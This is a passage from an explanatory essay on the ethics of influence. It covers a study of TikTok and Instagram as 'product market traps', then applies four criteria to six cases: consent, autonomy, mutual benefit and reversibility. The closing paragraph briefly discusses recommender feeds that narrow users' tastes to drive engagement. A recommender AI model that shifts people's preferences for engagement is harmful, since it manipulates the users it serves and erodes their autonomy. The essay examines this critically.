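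A lasting effect can also be welcome, such as when it corrects a mistaken belief. The same paper describes an experiment by Corbett and Tangen in which a conversation with an AI corrected people's misconceptions about psychology. Two months later, these people still held fewer misconceptions than those who had a neutral conversation.

### Products that people would pay to be rid of

Sometimes a person can leave but would benefit only if others left too. In *Product market traps in social media*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026) call a product a trap if people feel pressure to use it because others do, but would prefer that it didn't exist. They asked more than 1,000 American college students to put a price on giving up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks, and told them their answers could lead to real payments.

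| Average value to current users | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when other participants at their university are also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for all participants at their university, including themselves, to quit | $24 | $6 |

The average user is $24 worse off when everyone on campus uses TikTok than when nobody does. If that user then quits alone, they lose another $55, which leaves them $79 worse off than if nobody had it. Each user is therefore better off staying on TikTok, even though they would prefer that nobody had it. Researchers who asked only about quitting alone would conclude that TikTok benefits its users by $55.

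This challenges estimates like those of Aral and colleagues, who conclude that social media creates a great deal of value for its users, but who assume that everyone else stays on the platform. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2025), Bursztyn and colleagues report that the usual measure also gave a positive result for the students, but that the result turned negative once they counted the harm to people who don't use the platforms. The average amount that students would pay for everyone to quit rose to $43 for TikTok and $9 for Instagram when non-users were included.

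Among users who wanted a world without the platform, 76% on Instagram and 40% on TikTok said they kept using it mainly for fear of missing out. Only 5% of respondents wanted a world without Maps, which has no social component, so the results don't just reflect a general dislike of apps.

The findings may not apply to older people, who probably worry less about missing out. About 60% of the students who used TikTok put a negative value on having it on campus for the four weeks, but only 33% said they would prefer to live in a world without it. Some may have wanted only a temporary break. A ban would also harm the many users who did value the platforms.

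Bursztyn and colleagues point out that a company can profit from a trap by making life harder for people who don't use its product. TikTok, for example, hides comments from people without an account. Friends could agree to quit together. Some of the researchers have started a company that organises such breaks, so they have a commercial interest in the idea.

Platforms can get stuck in a similar way. *Why Efficient Reforms Fail* (2026) describes how a company that drops a feature such as infinite scroll may lose users and advertising to competitors that keep it. It argues that governments may sometimes have to ban the feature, because a fine leaves it available. Sweden solved the same kind of problem by switching all its drivers to the right side of the road on one morning.

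### A binding promise and a harmless trick

Reversibility alone can't separate legitimate from wrongful influence. Suppose Ben promises to look after Anna's dog for a fortnight, and she flies to Australia. He can't easily back out, but she has done nothing wrong by relying on him. The promise is useful to her because he can't drop it whenever something better comes up.

Suppose a shop's website falsely says that only one coat is left. A customer hurries to buy it, discovers the lie an hour later and gets a full refund. The customer has lost only an hour, but the shop has still wronged them by lying to get the sale. Easy refunds might make such tricks more tempting, because fewer customers would complain.

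### The four criteria applied to six cases

The table applies all four criteria to cases from earlier sections. The savings commitment is the locked account in the Philippines, the obstructed cancellation is Amazon Prime's, and the announced prediction is the false claim that an AI had predicted which boxes people would take.

| Case | Consent | Autonomy | Mutual benefit | Reversibility | Do the criteria disagree? |
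|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving side | No | Hardly affected | Yes, compared with having no rule | Only for everyone at once, at great cost | Yes |
| Jaywalking law | Only through elected governments | Somewhat reduced | Disputed, since drivers gained more | Yes, by repeal | Yes |
| Savings commitment | Yes | Kept | For some clients | Not until the chosen date or amount | Yes |
| Obstructed cancellation | Missing for many customers | Reduced | Not for people trying to leave | Allowed, but burdened | No, all count against it |
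| Personalised feed | Weak | Unclear | Yes, compared with no feed; unclear compared with a fair one | Easy to close, but tastes may not return | Yes |
| Announced prediction | To the game, but not to the false claim | Options kept, judgement misled | Yes, compared with no game | Probably, since any effect seems brief | Yes |

The baseline matters even in a case as small as the announced prediction. Participants in the first study gained at least $3 compared with not playing. But more people gave up the guaranteed dollar in the AI group than in the spinning-wheel group. If the false story caused this difference, it cost the average participant about 15 cents.

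None of the four criteria is strictly necessary. A rule about which side of the road to drive on doesn't need each driver's consent. Someone who promises to visit a lonely uncle every Sunday may gain nothing from it, and Ben's promise is binding even though he can't easily revoke it. Autonomy comes closest to being necessary, because it is hard to justify an influence that leaves someone unable to run their own life. But smaller interferences, such as pulling a stranger out of the path of a bus, can be acceptable.

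An arrangement can also meet all four criteria and still be wrong. Suppose the owners of the only two petrol stations in a town secretly agree to charge the same high price. Both consent with full understanding, both profit, and either can withdraw at any time. Each also becomes easier for the other to predict. Their customers pay more, but the criteria cover only the people who made the agreement. A rule against harming outsiders would exclude this case, but it would also exclude many ordinary activities, such as opening a shop with lower prices, which harms competitors.

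The criteria therefore seem more useful as evidence than as a checklist. The driving rule meets two of the four, autonomy and mutual benefit. The false announcement also meets two, mutual benefit and reversibility, but a company that misled people like this for profit would be much harder to defend than a rule of the road.

How much weight each criterion deserves depends partly on the others. A music app that people can leave without losing anything needs less careful consent than a savings account that locks up their money for a year. Consent and autonomy also overlap, so a single lie can damage both, and counting them separately would exaggerate the lie's importance.

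The danger of weighing is that a company could claim that large benefits outweigh almost anything. But Amazon's fast deliveries don't excuse the six clicks needed to cancel, because it could have provided the same deliveries with a clear cancellation button. Drivers, by contrast, couldn't have safe roads if each chose which side to drive on. To justify a feed that narrows its users' tastes, a company would have to show that they wouldn't enjoy one that narrowed them less about as much. Carroll and colleagues' simulations suggest that this would be difficult, since recommenders penalised for changing users' preferences still produced a good deal of engagement.
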